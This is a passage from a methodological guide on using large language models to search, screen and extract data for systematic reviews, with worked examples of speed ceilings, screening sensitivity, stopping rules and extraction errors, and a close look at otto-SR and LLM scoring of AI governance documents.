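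otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Since it was updating the reviews as well as reproducing them, this doesn't mean that the authors had missed 50. The median number of studies it wrongly excluded from a review was 0. In two reviews, the new meta-analysis found a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) where the original had not. In a third, the effect stopped being significant. A result can cross that line after a small change in the numbers, but a change in 3 reviews out of 12 is enough to matter to anyone who relies on them.

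The claims about otto-SR's speed need more care. In the first version of the abstract, which infoDOCKET's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces, the developers said they had done this in two days and that it represented about 12 work-years. Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that they had updated one review in 20 minutes. *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that the 12 work-years assume one year for each review. At the median of 1,110 hours per review cited earlier, 12 reviews would take about 6.4 work-years. That is still a huge amount of work for two days, but otto-SR did not do all of it, because the Cochrane authors had already settled the questions and inclusion criteria, and someone still had to interpret the results.

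Two human reviewers also examined every discrepancy, and the changed results come from the data after that check. The abstract doesn't report how long the check took, so the two days can't be used to estimate the time to a verified result. The first version said that LLMs could update reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The later version drops both phrases and the two-day claim, and says only that LLMs can update reviews rapidly.

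When otto-SR reproduced an existing review, people could look for errors wherever its output disagreed with the original. A new review has no original to compare with, so someone facing a new and urgent question would have to check far more of the output to find the same errors. The developers also tested otto-SR themselves, which is a reason to wait for independent results before relying on it.

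Developers described several newer pipelines in 2026. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline with five points at which a person has to step in, but does not test it. *LUMEN* (2026) runs from the search strategy to a drafted manuscript. Its developers measured the cost of each phase in five areas of medicine and found that spending more did not predict a better result. Having several AI agents work together made screening worse, although extraction needed it. The most elaborate pipeline is therefore not necessarily the most accurate.

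No published trial appears to have timed a whole review with 2026 models yet. The closest is CESAR, the Cochrane study described earlier, which covers only screening and extraction. According to Gartlehner, it will include 10 to 15 review updates and test both partly and fully automated work. The researchers will time each task from its start until the output has been verified, which is the time a team with a deadline needs to know. The study tests two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and Gartlehner discloses that his employer, RTI International, has a stake in Nested Knowledge. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

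### The ceiling on speed

In the BIT trial, the human-only researcher spent 117.75 hours on the review, including 34 + 32.5 = 66.5 hours on analysis and synthesis. If AI had done those two phases instantly, 51.25 hours of other work would remain, making the review 117.75 / 51.25 = 2.3 times as fast. That is the largest possible gain from using AI for those two phases alone.

In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole review becomes

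1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / *s*)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Here *p* is 66.5 / 117.75, or 56%. Doing that part twice as fast gives an overall gain of 1.4, and doing it ten times as fast gives 2.0. Everything beyond that, up to infinite speed, adds only another 0.3.

In the trial, AI made the work 1.3 times as fast overall. It roughly halved the time for analysis and synthesis, which alone would have made the work 1.4 times as fast, but the other phases grew from 51.25 hours to 57 because selection and revision took longer.

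A pipeline raises the ceiling by taking on more phases.

| Work that AI does in no time | Hours left | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and synthesis | 51.25 | 2.3 |
| Everything before revision, if the draft needs as much revision as BIT's AI-assisted one | 27 | 4.4 |
| Everything before revision, if the draft needs only as much as BIT's human one | 18.25 | 6.5 |

Moving from the second row to the third depends entirely on how much work people have to do on the drafts they receive, so improving the drafts would help more than producing them faster.

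These ceilings come from one small review with a shortlist of about 20 studies. In a full systematic review with tens of thousands of records, screening takes a larger share of the hours, so automating it could save more. But figures from Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software, show the same pattern. Its *13 Rapid Reviews in Record Time* gives a total of 245 hours for 13 reviews, of which fewer than 55 went on searching, screening and tagging the data. The rest went on interpretation, presentation and writing. Cutting the time for searching, screening and tagging to zero would have made the work only 1.3 times as fast.

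### Why checking and revision set the pace

A person takes the same time to check a number against a paper whichever model extracted it. So as the AI's share of the total time shrinks, checking and revision come to take up most of it.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, OpenAI's o3-mini took about 10 hours to screen abstracts, rate risk of bias and extract data, compared with about 116 hours for people working in duplicate. Its mean accuracy was 92%. The study recommends that a person verify the results, which would add to the AI's 10 hours.

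The model answered 22 questions about risk of bias and extracted 23 items for each article. The reported costs imply about 33 articles, so there were roughly 1,500 answers to check. If 8% were wrong, about 120 were errors, and the checker couldn't know which. Checking everything would take 25 hours at one minute per answer, which is an assumption and probably a generous one. That would bring the total to 35 hours, so the work would be about 3 times as fast as the human version instead of nearly 12 times.

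Checking isn't much easier when the tool points to its sources. *ReviewPilot* (2026), another pipeline, supplies excerpts from the paper with the data it extracts. For 70% to 71% of the fields, the answer fully matched the reference standard and at least one excerpt was in the paper. The excerpts save the checker from searching the paper, but someone still has to read them and judge whether they support the answer.

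Setting a tool to be cautious can also move work back to people. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year programme in which researchers tuned AI to miss almost no relevant papers in full-text screening. It caught at least 99% of them but rejected only 6% to 22% of the irrelevant papers, so people still had to read most of the irrelevant ones. The researchers found AI more useful for extracting data and drafting text, and concluded that it is a strong aid to experts but not ready to work independently.

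Revision also involves waiting for readers, which counts of hours worked leave out. In the BIT trial, senior staff at BIT and in the government departments read the drafts and suggested changes. If two such readers are free only on Thursday, finishing a draft on Monday instead of Wednesday won't get their comments any sooner. The team should book these readers before it starts work.

It therefore makes sense to plan backwards from the hours people have for checking. Suppose a team has 40 hours for checking in the final week. At one minute per answer, it can check 2,400 answers, or about 53 studies with 45 items each. If a pipeline returns 114 studies, as otto-SR did across its 12 reviews, checking everything would take more than 85 hours. The team could cut the form to 21 items per study, find more checkers, or check only the studies and numbers that could change the decision. If it does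 none of these, more than half of the answers will reach the decision-maker unchecked.

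## Finding and screening the studies

*A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) notes that a team can go back to a record it wrongly rejected but can hardly recover a study the search never returned.

### Keyword searches, AI search tools and research agents

A keyword search matches exact words. The searcher lists alternative terms for each part of the question, then joins the alternatives with OR and the parts with AND. For the review of labels on AI-written political messages, the string might be (label OR disclosure) AND ("AI-generated" OR "machine-written") AND (persuasion OR opinion). Another team can run the same string in the same database and get the same records, apart from those added since.

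Keyword searches can miss relevant papers that use different terms. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine learning models, used a keyword search of arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, and DBLP, an index of computer science. The search returned 126,244 records but missed about one in seven of the papers already known to be relevant. Many of the missed papers were foundational ones whose abstracts never use the vocabulary of language models, and others didn't use the field's standard terms. Searches on AI governance can miss papers for the same reason. For example, a paper on computing thresholds may be directly relevant to a regulator's question without containing the word "governance" or "regulation".

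Reusing a published search string in another database is also risky. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) reran published strategies on OpenAlex, a free index of research, and retrieved only 24.5% of the papers in the reviews' reference lists. That figure understates how well the strategies work, because reference lists include background reading that the searches weren't designed to find.

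An LLM can write the search string. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested this on 81 published medical reviews. On average, the searches found 62% of the studies each review included, and 87% after the researchers improved the prompt that splits each question into its parts. With the better prompt, 62 searches found every included study, 3 found none, and the other 16 must have found about half on average. A team can get some idea of which group its own search belongs to by asking experts for ten or so relevant studies and checking that the search returns them.

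AI search tools such as Elicit take a question in ordinary language and look for papers close to it in meaning, so they can find some papers that a keyword search misses. Lau and Golder, in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, compared Elicit with traditional searches in four reviews. About 42% of Elicit's results were relevant, compared with about 8% for the traditional searches. Elicit also found some studies that the traditional searches missed, but its sensitivity was too low to replace those searches. Grainger and Singsaas, in *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, warn that such a tool can only find what its underlying database covers. It may also favour well-published, Western or English-language research over grey literature.

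Searches with these tools are also hard to repeat. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises a test in which the same Elicit search, run three times, returned 246, 169 and 172 articles. These figures are second-hand, but *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* also found that different users of AI chat tools got very different results. The chat tools returned few articles at a time and often repeated them, which could lead a searcher to conclude too early that nothing was left to find. A team that uses such a tool should save each list of results with the date and the tool's version.

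Research agents go further by running searches, opening pages, following links and writing a report on their own. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared seven of them with experts who had collected papers on the same topics. The best agent found 20.9% of the papers the experts had cited. The best of three newer agents tested later found 25.1%, and those agents did better mainly by listing more papers. The papers experts cite aren't the same as the studies a systematic review includes, but an agent that misses about three quarters of the experts' papers can't be the main search.

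AI agents can open company documents and government reports that bibliographic databases don't index. EPPI Centre slides suggest using agentic tools for tasks such as supplementary searches and citation tracking at the end of screening. The main fault of agents in a review is that they don't record which studies they excluded, as *ReviewPilot* points out, so nobody can check those decisions.

None of these methods gives a team access to paywalled papers. In *SciLitBench*, a test set built from a real review of automation in evidence synthesis (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), 1,819 records passed abstract screening but only 1,012 full texts went on to the next stage. ReviewPilot tries publishers, open-access sources and preprint servers in turn, then lists the papers it couldn't get for people to add. A government team should arrange library access before it starts, because an AI tool without the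 full text may judge a study by its abstract alone.

With a deadline of a few weeks, it makes sense to start with keyword searches of at least two databases, then use AI tools to look for papers those searches missed. When an AI tool finds a relevant one, the searcher can add the paper's terms to the search string and run the search again.

### What a search on AI governance must cover

ReviewPilot searches PubMed, arXiv and OpenAlex. For an AI governance question, that would cover the first row of this table and little else.

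| Evidence | Where to look | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | arXiv and at least one general index | Later versions with different results |
| System cards | Developers' websites | Revisions after the model's release |
| Evaluators' reports | Websites of government institutes and independent testing organisations | Tests of a version that differs from the released one |
| Laws and official guidance | Websites of legislatures and regulators | Drafts, amendments and start dates |
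| Incident reports | Incident databases, company disclosures, court records and news | Several reports of one event, and incidents that nobody reported |

Keyword searches work badly for most of these sources. For system cards, it is better to list every developer and model in scope and then look for each card. This makes the search repeatable and shows which models have no card. The searcher should note the date of each visit and save a copy of the document, since a company can change or remove it.

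The same test may appear in a system card, an evaluator's report and a preprint. The team should link these documents at this stage, or the synthesis may count one result three times.

### How an LLM screens a record

To hand screening to an LLM, the reviewers first split the inclusion criteria into questions that an abstract can answer. For the review of labels, they might ask:

- Did the study show people a political message?
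- Did some of them see a label naming AI as the author?
- Did others see the same message without the label?
- Did the researchers measure people's opinions?

The model marks each screening question "yes", "no" or "unclear". A "no" on any question excludes the record, but an "unclear" doesn't, because abstracts often leave out the details needed to decide.

The questions go into a prompt together with the title, the abstract, definitions of the terms and instructions for borderline cases. Zabaleta and Lin tried three prompts on 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They scored the results with F2, which combines precision and sensitivity but gives more weight to sensitivity:

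F2 = 5 × precision × sensitivity / (4 × precision + sensitivity)

Asking the model whether the abstract met the inclusion criteria raised F2 by 17% compared with a generic request. When the prompt also required the model to reason explicitly about exclusion, the gain was 28.8%. Adding a few examples of past decisions did not help on average.

The model should return a reason with each decision. In ReviewPilot, the model chooses one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and names the deciding rule. The system excludes only records labelled "definitely exclude" or "probably exclude", so it keeps uncertain records and any for which the model fails to respond. It also asks the model for a quotation from the title or abstract, and flags an exclusion if it can't find the quotation there. But the flagged record stays excluded unless someone overrules the model.

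The model then reads the full text of each remaining paper and answers the questions again. System cards and most official documents go straight to this pass because they have no standard abstract. In Zabaleta and Lin's test, some smaller models gave a usable yes or no only about 40% of the time when given a whole paper. Examples helped more at this stage when researchers added a quotation and a one-sentence justification to each. This raised the average F2 from 0.551 to 0.633.

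Reviewers usually need several attempts to write a good screening prompt. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes how researchers refined prompts for GPT-4o on 1,045 records from a living review, then tested them on 11,939 more and on two updates. The model kept every study that the reviewers finally included, but between 58% and 100% of the records they had let through at the abstract stage. A screener's measured performance therefore depends on which human decision is used as the reference standard, and the final decision matters more for the finished review.

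### otto-SR against human screeners

The previous section described how the otto-SR pipeline updated 12 Cochrane reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a separate test of its screening on 32,357 citations from five reviews. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Specificity was almost the same, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers.

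The human figure is surprisingly low, since *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* says it compared otto-SR with a dual human workflow. The 13% miss rate cited earlier for a single screener comes from *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, which reports a randomised trial in which 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that pairs of reviewers in that trial had a sensitivity of 97.5%. By that standard, otto-SR is about as good as two people.

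The reference standard, which was the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening, probably explains part of the gap. The original reviewers had written the criteria and could discuss difficult cases, while the researchers in the test had to reproduce decisions that others had made. If the 81.7% covers both the abstract and full-text passes, it also combines the losses from both. A pair of researchers who kept 90% of relevant studies in each pass would end with 81%.

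People in similar positions have done about as badly in other studies. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 77.5% for the best human screener. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, trained volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%), and the review team thought that five practice records had been too few to prepare them. otto-SR's test therefore shows that it can outperform people who apply someone else's criteria. The update of the 12 Cochrane reviews compares it with the teams that wrote the criteria. otto-SR's developers report that it found a median of 2 eligible studies per review that those teams had probably missed.

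The reference standard can be wrong. Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, had one expert screen each of 5,263 records on ways of establishing causes of death, then had a model screen them without seeing the answers. The model's decisions exposed 11 of 14 known labelling errors. When an expert later reviewed 1,346 disagreements between the model and the human decisions, 114 (8%) led to a changed decision. Most disagreements were the model's mistakes, so errors in the reference standard would make the model look only slightly worse than it is.

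According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR's developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, so outsiders can't yet repeat its test. Results for other models vary. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models, each on the same five reviews. When screening abstracts, Llama 3.1 found between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%.

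### An example with 10,000 records

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant. At otto-SR's rates, the screener finds 0.967 × 200 = 193 of them and misses 7. It also wrongly keeps 0.021 × 9,800 = 206 irrelevant records. People then have about 400 records to read instead of 10,000.

A team that can't accept 7 missed studies might combine two models and keep any record that either one selects. *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity* tested this approach with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 736 records from 16 Cochrane reviews. Sensitivity was 99.7%, but specificity fell to 49.3%, because an irrelevant record stays in if either model selects it.

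| Screener | Relevant found | Relevant missed | Wrongly kept | Left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in otto-SR's test | 163 | 37 | 186 | 349 |
| otto-SR | 193 | 7 | 206 | 399 |
| GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 1 | 4,969 | 5,168 |

The two-model combination finds 6 more studies than otto-SR but leaves nearly 4,800 more records to read, or about 800 for each extra study. At one minute per record, that is about 13 hours of reading per extra study, which is a poor use of time if the field holds many similar studies. But if two studies could each reverse the decision, as in the example used to set the requirements, otto-SR would miss at least one of them 6.5% of the time (1 − 0.967²), which is above the 4% limit. The combination would miss at least one 0.6% of the time, unless the two models tend to miss the same studies, which a later section discusses.

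The comparison is rough because the two tests used different records. The 49.3% specificity is probably also an underestimate. The models screened only abstracts, while the reference standard came from full texts, so some of the records counted as wrongly kept could not have been ruled out from their abstracts alone.

Zabaleta and Lin got a better trade-off by combining the votes of several models. One combination found every relevant record in their evaluation set and cut the reading by about 90%. The reduction was 93.7% at a sensitivity of 98%, and 94.3% at 95%. For 10,000 records, the team would read about 1,000 at full sensitivity, 630 at 98% and 570 at 95%, so going below 98% would save little more reading. However, the perfect sensitivity was measured on at most 52 relevant records, and when the researchers checked 500 of the records that the models later rejected, they found 2 relevant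 ones.

The example also leaves out the studies that the search missed. If the search found only six in every seven relevant studies, as in *The Illusion of Replacement*, there were 233 in total. The search missed 33 and otto-SR wrongly excluded 7, for an overall sensitivity of 83%. Replacing otto-SR with a perfect screener would raise that to 86%, while halving the number missed by the search would raise it to about 90%. A team with a good screener and a day to spare should therefore use it to improve the search.

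### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy (the share of correct decisions) can be higher for a useless screener than for a useful one. In the first section's example, a screener that rejected all 10,000 records would be 98% accurate, compared with 97.9% for otto-SR.

This happens in real tests too. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a comparison of 18 LLMs. In one review, 172 of about 4,500 records were relevant, and gemma:7b found none of them but had an accuracy of 96.2%. A team choosing by accuracy would have preferred it to llama3.1:8b, which found 82 but had an accuracy of only 91.8% because it also kept 281 irrelevant records.

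Precision falls when relevant records are rare. In Sanghera and colleagues' study, the best precision on a balanced set of 800 records was 92.7%. On 119,695 records from realistic searches for 23 Cochrane reviews, the best models had a precision of between 0.4% and 9.6%. At 0.4%, people would read 250 records to find one relevant study. A team can therefore infer little from high precision in a vendor's test unless the test had about the same share of relevant records as the team's own search.

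Madeyski and colleagues recommend weighting each type of error. If a missed study counts ten times as much as an irrelevant record kept, gemma:7b's errors total 172 × 10 = 1,720 and Llama3.1:8b's total 90 × 10 + 281 = 1,181. The ratio is a judgement that the people who will use the review should make. Madeyski and colleagues also propose a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a screener's decisions agree with the reference standard and is about 0 for guessing. In one software engineering review with 9,695 articles, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones, while the model with the best weighted score missed 5.8%.

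A reader can calculate any of these measures from four counts: relevant records kept, relevant records rejected, irrelevant records kept and irrelevant records rejected. Only 7 of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined reported all four. A team should ask a tool's developer for these counts and check that records on which the model gave no answer count as kept, since a person would have to read them.

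### When AI only ranks the records

If the reviewers read the whole ranked list, they see every study on it, and most of the important ones early. They save time only if they stop before the end, and then they miss any important studies further down.

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the 144,120 abstracts. They had decided beforehand to call a tool highly useful if it placed every included study in the first 500 records or the first 15%. GPT-5 placed 425 of the 535 main publications (79%) in the first 15%. Reviewers would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find all the main publications, and 96% to find all the supplementary ones, such as protocols and interim results.

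ASReview, a specialised tool that learns from each decision the reviewer makes, did somewhat better. In ten of the reviews, 89% of the 419 included publications came up in the first 500 records, leaving 46 unfound. Sung and colleagues stopped at 500 and acknowledge that the rest might have appeared soon afterwards.

These results show that a fixed cut-off is unsafe for a review that needs every study. They don't contradict otto-SR's results, because otto-SR judged each record against the criteria rather than ranking records against one another.

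Another common rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant records, such as 100 in a row. Suppose reviewers have read 3,000 of the 10,000 records and found 193 of the 200 relevant ones. If the other 7 are scattered evenly among the remaining 7,000, the chance that the next 100 records contain none of them is about 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. Reviewers following the rule would usually stop with all 7 still unread. Even a run of 1,000 irrelevant records would occur about a third of the time.

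A third rule is to estimate the total number of relevant records and stop after finding a set share of them. Suppose the reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 records and find 20 relevant ones. They estimate that there are 200 in total and stop when they have found 190, or 95%. But the sample is also compatible with a total from about 120 to 310. If the true number is 250, they will have stopped at 76%. A larger sample narrows the range but uses up some of the time that ranking was supposed to save.

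Developers often report the work saved at 95% recall, which is the share of records left unread when the reviewers have found 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% they would expect to save by skipping records at random. If reviewers reach that point after 3,000 of 10,000 records, the figure is 70% − 5% = 65%. *Toward Automating the Selection of Articles Reporting EQ-5D Data* cites savings of 60% to 90% for ranking tools from before LLMs. A team working on a new question can't tell when it has reached 95%, because, unlike the researchers who calculated these savings, it doesn't already know which records are relevant.

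Leaving studies unread may or may not change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one analysis in which having one person screen a ranked list changed no conclusions, and another in which single screening, one of four shortcuts tested, substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases. A team that has to stop early to meet a deadline should tell the decision-makers how many records nobody read. It can also have an LLM check the unread records against the criteria, then have a person review any that the LLM doesn't clearly exclude.

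## Extracting the data

The extraction form covers the population, the intervention and comparator, the outcome and when it was measured, and the size of the effect and its uncertainty. The numbers needed to work out the effect and its uncertainty depend on the kind of outcome. *AutoForest* (2026), a tool that prepares data for meta-analysis, extracts the number of events and participants in each group for a yes-or-no outcome such as death. For a measured outcome such as blood pressure, it extracts each group's size, mean and standard deviation (how widely individuals vary around the mean).

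To have an LLM fill in the form, the team gives it the paper's text, the fields and a rule for coding each one. *ReviewPilot* asks the model for a value, a word-for-word excerpt and a page number, and tells it to leave a field blank unless the paper states or necessarily implies a value. For an invented study of labels on AI-written political messages, the result might look like this.

| Field | Value | Passage in the paper |
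|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 with the label, 100 without | "We assigned 100 readers to each group." |
| Outcome | Agreement, from 0 to 100 | "Readers rated their agreement from 0 to 100." |
| Mean with the label | 52 | "Agreement averaged 52 (1.0) with the label and 54 (1.0) without." |
| Mean without the label | 54 | The same sentence |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 in each group | The same sentence |

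The last value is wrong. According to a note in the paper, the figures in brackets are standard errors, not standard deviations. ReviewPilot would still mark this field "verified", because that label means only that the excerpt appears in the paper.

Each number also has to be linked to the right group, outcome and time point. A trial with two groups, three outcomes and four time points reports 24 means, only one of which belongs in any given field. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) treats these links as a particularly hard test for LLMs. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a pipeline to preserve them. In seven end-to-end cases, it achieved an F1 score, which weights precision and sensitivity equally, of 77%, about 10 points above the best competing method.

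Numbers that appear only in charts need to be extracted separately. *meta-pipe*, for example, can't reliably extract data from figures, supplementary files or complex tables that run over several pages, so someone has to collect that data by hand.

### How accurate LLMs are on their own

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that, in its developers' own test, otto-SR extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. The test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. The reference standard was the original reviews' data after blinded adjudication, so mistakes by the original reviewers should have distorted the result less than in the screening test. Although there were only about nine data points per study, nearly half the studies would have at least one wrong value if the errors were spread evenly (1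 − 0.931⁹ = 47%).

A team that included Oxford researchers had less success, especially with numbers. They built an open-source system on GPT-4o using 290 trials from a review of therapy for insomnia. On five newer trials from the same review, the system was 61.6% accurate. With the same prompts, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.3% overall, including 81.7% for text fields such as drug names and 74.2% for numbers.

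GPT-4o did best on ten psoriasis trials that other researchers had already used to test Claude 2. Its accuracy was 84.4% when it filled in the whole form at once, and 96.3% when the team asked for four fields at a time and asked again about any it had left blank. But on the insomnia trials, the same change cut accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%. After the change, the model correctly left fewer than 3% of inapplicable fields blank, down from about 70%. The psoriasis papers had few missing values, so this fault had little chance to show. The team concluded that the system could help a human reviewer with text fields but couldn't yet replace people for extracting numbers.

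Newer models have also struggled to extract anything beyond simple fields. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting 22 fields from 91 papers.

| Type of field | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Simple categories | 88.9% to 92.9% |
| Text of medium complexity | 47.0% to 63.3% |
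| Clinical judgement, or facts from several sections | 2.7% to 15.5% |

An answer had to match the reference standard exactly, so the lower figures understate the models' accuracy. All four models scored 0% on the field for each paper's main performance measure because they expressed the answer differently from the experts. A form that specifies the unit, format and number of decimal places would prevent some of these mismatches.

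ReviewPilot's developers tested it with three models from 2026 on 178 papers about epidemics. The best F1 was 0.788 on five fields, such as the transmission routes a paper modelled. The developers had refined the system's prompt-writing instructions using scores from the same collection of papers, so it may do worse on new papers.

An AI system can score very highly on data extraction when the fields are easy to fill in. In *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, Challener and O’Horo (October 2026) criticised a trial that had reported 100% accuracy with o3. The trial's seven fields included the theme, the place and a short summary, all of which a reader could get from the abstract. None covered an effect estimate or the number of participants behind it. Before relying on a published accuracy figure, a team should therefore check whether the test included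 the kinds of fields the team needs.

### AI-assisted extraction in real reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that review teams could use now, in which an LLM fills in the extraction form and a person checks it. The study compared this method with human-only extraction in six ongoing systematic reviews, using 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. The adjudicators didn't know which method had produced which data. The LLMs were three versions of Claude, the latest being 3.5 Sonnet.

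| | AI with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Sensitivity here means the share of the papers' reported data that the extractors recorded correctly. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 14 hours for a review of 20 studies, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. The confidence intervals for major errors overlap, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevented such errors. The results suggest that a team can save time without losing accuracy, as long as a person checks the output.

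Neither method was especially reliable. The forms had about 148 data elements per study, so an error rate of 2.5% means three or four major errors per study. If CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way, both methods would fall below its 92% limit for dropping a tool. A tool that matches human performance may therefore not be accurate enough for a decision that depends on a few numbers.

The most common error with both methods was missing data. Comparing the filled-in values with their excerpts won't reveal these omissions, so a checker also has to search the paper for anything the model left blank.

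It isn't yet clear whether a model can do this checking itself. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol, posted in June, for testing whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 can find and correct its own errors. The protocol also includes repeating the extraction after a week and again after a month to see whether the answers change.

### How one wrong number can change the result

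In these percentages, a wrong country name counts as much as a wrong effect size. The wrong standard deviation in the labels study is the only error in the form, but it makes the effect look ten times as large as it is.

A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With 100 readers in each group and a standard error of 1, the standard deviation is 1 × √100 = 10. To combine studies that measured opinion on different scales, reviewers often divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation. The label lowered agreement by 2 points, so the correct effect is 2 / 10 = 0.2, which is small. Entering the standard error as the standard deviation would make the effect 2 / 1 = 2.0, which would mean the average reader without the label agreed more strongly than about 98% of those who saw it.

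Suppose four other studies of the same size each found an effect of 0.2. The combined effect should be 0.2, but the error raises it to about 0.46 in the simplest kind of meta-analysis. A model that lets the effect vary between studies gives about 0.55, because it weights the five studies nearly equally.

If all five studies used the same scale, reviewers could combine the differences in points. Misreading the bracket would then leave the labels study's effect at 2 points but make its standard error a tenth of the true value. Since the weights depend on the square of the standard error, this study would count 100 times as much as it should and carry 96% of the total weight instead of 20%. If the other four studies had each found a difference of 6 points, the combined result would fall from 5.2 to about 2.2, and an agency that acts on anything above 5 would wrongly decide not to act.

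Simple checks in a spreadsheet would catch this error.

| Check | With the wrong value of 1 | With the correct value of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with other studies on the same scale | Far below their values of, say, 8 to 12 | In line with them |
| Compare with the scale itself | About 95% of readers within 2 points of the mean, on a scale of 100 | About 95% within 20 points |
| Recalculate the p-value and compare it with the paper's | Far below 0.001 | About 0.16 |
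| Look for very large effects | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. The spreadsheet can also check that the group sizes add up to the total, that no group has more events than people, that each mean is within the range of its scale and that each confidence interval contains its estimate.

meta-pipe runs range and consistency checks automatically and has the model rate its own confidence in each value. Nobody has calibrated these ratings against actual accuracy, so a low one is a reason to check a value early, but a high one isn't a reason to skip it.

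None of these checks will reliably catch a plausible wrong number. If the model swapped the two groups in the labels study, every value in the table above would stay the same, but the label would seem to raise agreement instead of lowering it. A person should therefore check the direction of each main result against the text of the paper. A model that picks the wrong outcome will also usually copy the wrong time point and effect. For a study of an AI system, the form also needs the model version and test settings, because a score means little without them.

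### Laws and policy documents

Some details extracted from a law are as factual as a sample size, such as the date it takes effect or the body that enforces it. Others require interpretation. If a law requires developers to "take reasonable measures to identify serious risks" before releasing a model, one reader may record a duty to test the model, while another may consider a written risk assessment enough. An excerpt from the law helps them find the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

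*OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences on 150 data points from ten digital health papers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two human researchers scored 0.93 with each other, while the two larger LLMs scored between 0.75 and 0.78 with the researchers and 0.85 with each other. Achterberg and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the researchers' agreement with each other and the LLMs' agreement with them to discussions between the researchers that the prompts couldn't fully capture. A team can narrow this gap by writing down each decision about a borderline case and adding it to the prompt.

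The largest project to classify AI governance documents in this way uses AGORA, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery et al., 2025) describes a pilot that mapped more than 950 of them. It was a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The project has since grown to more than 1,000 documents. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the model scores each document from 1 to 3 on how well it covers each of 24 types of risk and 14 sectors of the economy. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least "multiple sentences", while minimal coverage of a sector means "no more than a few sentences". These length criteria overlap, so two careful people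 could easily disagree about how to score a law with three sentences on hospitals.

Before the mapping, the researchers compared five LLMs with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. CSET didn't say in its announcement how closely the model agreed with the reviewers. Even close agreement would be weak evidence, because six documents can't represent the variety of bills, executive orders and technical standards in AGORA. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has evaluated the method's reliability and is using spot checks while a systematic validation study is under way. Checking every score for a thousand documents, with 38 scores each and one minute per score, would take more than 600 hours.

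The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the model tends to score a document as covering a risk when it only contains governance-related language. A regulator who used the scores to look for gaps in the law might therefore miss some. The finding that few documents cover risks from interactions between AI systems is more believable, because this bias would make coverage look higher. But most of the documents are American, and many are proposals, so the finding may not hold for other countries or for laws in force. The paper on US federal governance uses these scores, so it may repeat their errors.

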